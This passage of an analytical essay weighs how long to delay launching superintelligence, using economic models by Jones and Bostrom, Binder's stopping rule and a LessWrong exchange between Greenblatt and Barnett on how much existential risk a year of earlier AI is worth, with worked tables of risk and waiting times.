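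An impersonal view can recommend decades of delay when the launch risk is high and an immediate launch when it is low. Once deaths and postponed benefits are negligible, the main reason not to wait is that something else might destroy civilisation first, and Binder's rule applies. Waiting then stops being worthwhile when the launch risk falls to about 1 percent in Binder's example, or 1.6 percent with Beckstead's higher figure for background risk.

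Barnett rejects this way of counting. If more than 10²³ people might live in the future and each has real moral weight, the eight billion alive now count for almost nothing, and Barnett doesn't think a moral view with that result is worth taking seriously. This is a good objection to basing the decision entirely on future people, but it's no reason to ignore them. Anyone who gives them moderate weight ends up between Binder's 1 percent and Bostrom's 18.6.

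In the economist Charles Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best length of time depends very strongly on γ, the quantity in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model that measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

A simplified version shows why. Say that running the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that growth ends when the planner switches it off. Say also that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. The planner should stop when another year of growth would raise the value of a year of life by less than 1 percent:

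| γ | Best time to run the AI | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 years | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% |

If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to the value of life, so the planner keeps accepting the risk until people are more than fifty times as rich. If γ is above 1, the value of a year of life has a ceiling, however rich people become, so there is soon little to gain from risking everyone's life for more consumption. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5, the central estimate Trammell and Aschenbrenner used, cuts the acceptable risk by three quarters.

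Jones also found that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI makes people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do. The case for hurrying therefore rests mainly on medicine, since people in already rich countries wouldn't lose much if greater wealth came a few years late.

### How much risk a year is worth

Some people skip the model and directly state the largest extra risk they would accept to have AI a year sooner. In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt, whose plans for buying time for safety work appeared earlier, put this figure at about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk per year, all things considered. Barnett, the other main participant, suspected that the common-sense figure was nearer to 1 point, citing how much more people and governments spend on health than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt thought people cared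 more about their children growing up than about defeating old age, which would support the lower figure. A third participant called even 0.1 very aggressive, guessing that societies would endorse something like 0.01 and that no government would knowingly take a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year earlier.

To decide on a delay, people have to compare their exchange rate, the reduction in risk that would justify a year of delay, with an estimate of how much a year would reduce the risk. Greenblatt believed that a well-timed slowdown of five years could easily halve the risk. If the risk is 30 percent, that is an average reduction of 3 percentage points a year, enough to justify the slowdown at any exchange rate in the discussion, including Barnett's. Barnett doubted that even a long delay would lower the risk by more than a tiny amount. If it lowered the risk by 0.05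 points a year, it would not be worthwhile even at Greenblatt's exchange rate. As Barnett noticed, they disagreed far more about what delay achieves than about values.

The price matters more for deciding when to stop. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, waiting ends when a further year saves less than the price:

| Accepted risk per year sooner, in points | Risk at which waiting stops | Years of waiting |
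|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 39 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 62 |

Each tenfold reduction in the risk a person would accept to launch a year sooner adds 23 years to the wait, but everyone in the table agrees that the world should keep waiting for the first 16 years. A person in the table who would accept 1 percent per year accepts a total risk of 10 percent. Someone elsewhere on LessWrong objected that this policy would more likely than not destroy humanity within a century. A 1 percent risk every year for 100 years does compound to 63 percent, but the policy only determines when to launch, and nobody needs to make that trade again afterward.

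The risk reduction needed to justify a year of delay also depends on more than a person's values. Greenblatt's threshold would drop from 0.1 to 0.002 percentage points if the only harm from delay were the deaths of people now alive. The difference comes from Greenblatt's assumption that the US government was already taking strong action against AI risk. A war or some other shock might end that careful period, and Greenblatt put the chance of this at around 1 percent a year. If a shock would raise the risk from AI by 10 points, each year of waiting adds 0.1 points of risk on average. This part of the threshold is a forecast of how delay affects risk, so anyone whose per-year estimate already includes such shocks should leave them out of the threshold to avoid counting them twice. Where governments are already careless, a shock would add less risk, so the threshold should be lower.

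The expected loss from a year's delay also depends on the launch risk, because delay postpones the benefits of AI only if the launch would succeed. At a launch risk of 75 percent, the loss is a quarter of what it would be if success were certain. How much risk people would trade for a year may also depend on whether AI comes earlier or later. Greenblatt suspected that people would refuse to add 0.1 percentage points of risk to get AI a year early, yet might also refuse to delay it by a year to remove 0.1 points, because both depart from what they expect.

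Better medicine could do more than anything else to reduce the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that ageing will slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting through fifty more years of safety research would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting nine and a half years does now, and many people who favour an early launch today would have good reason to wait.
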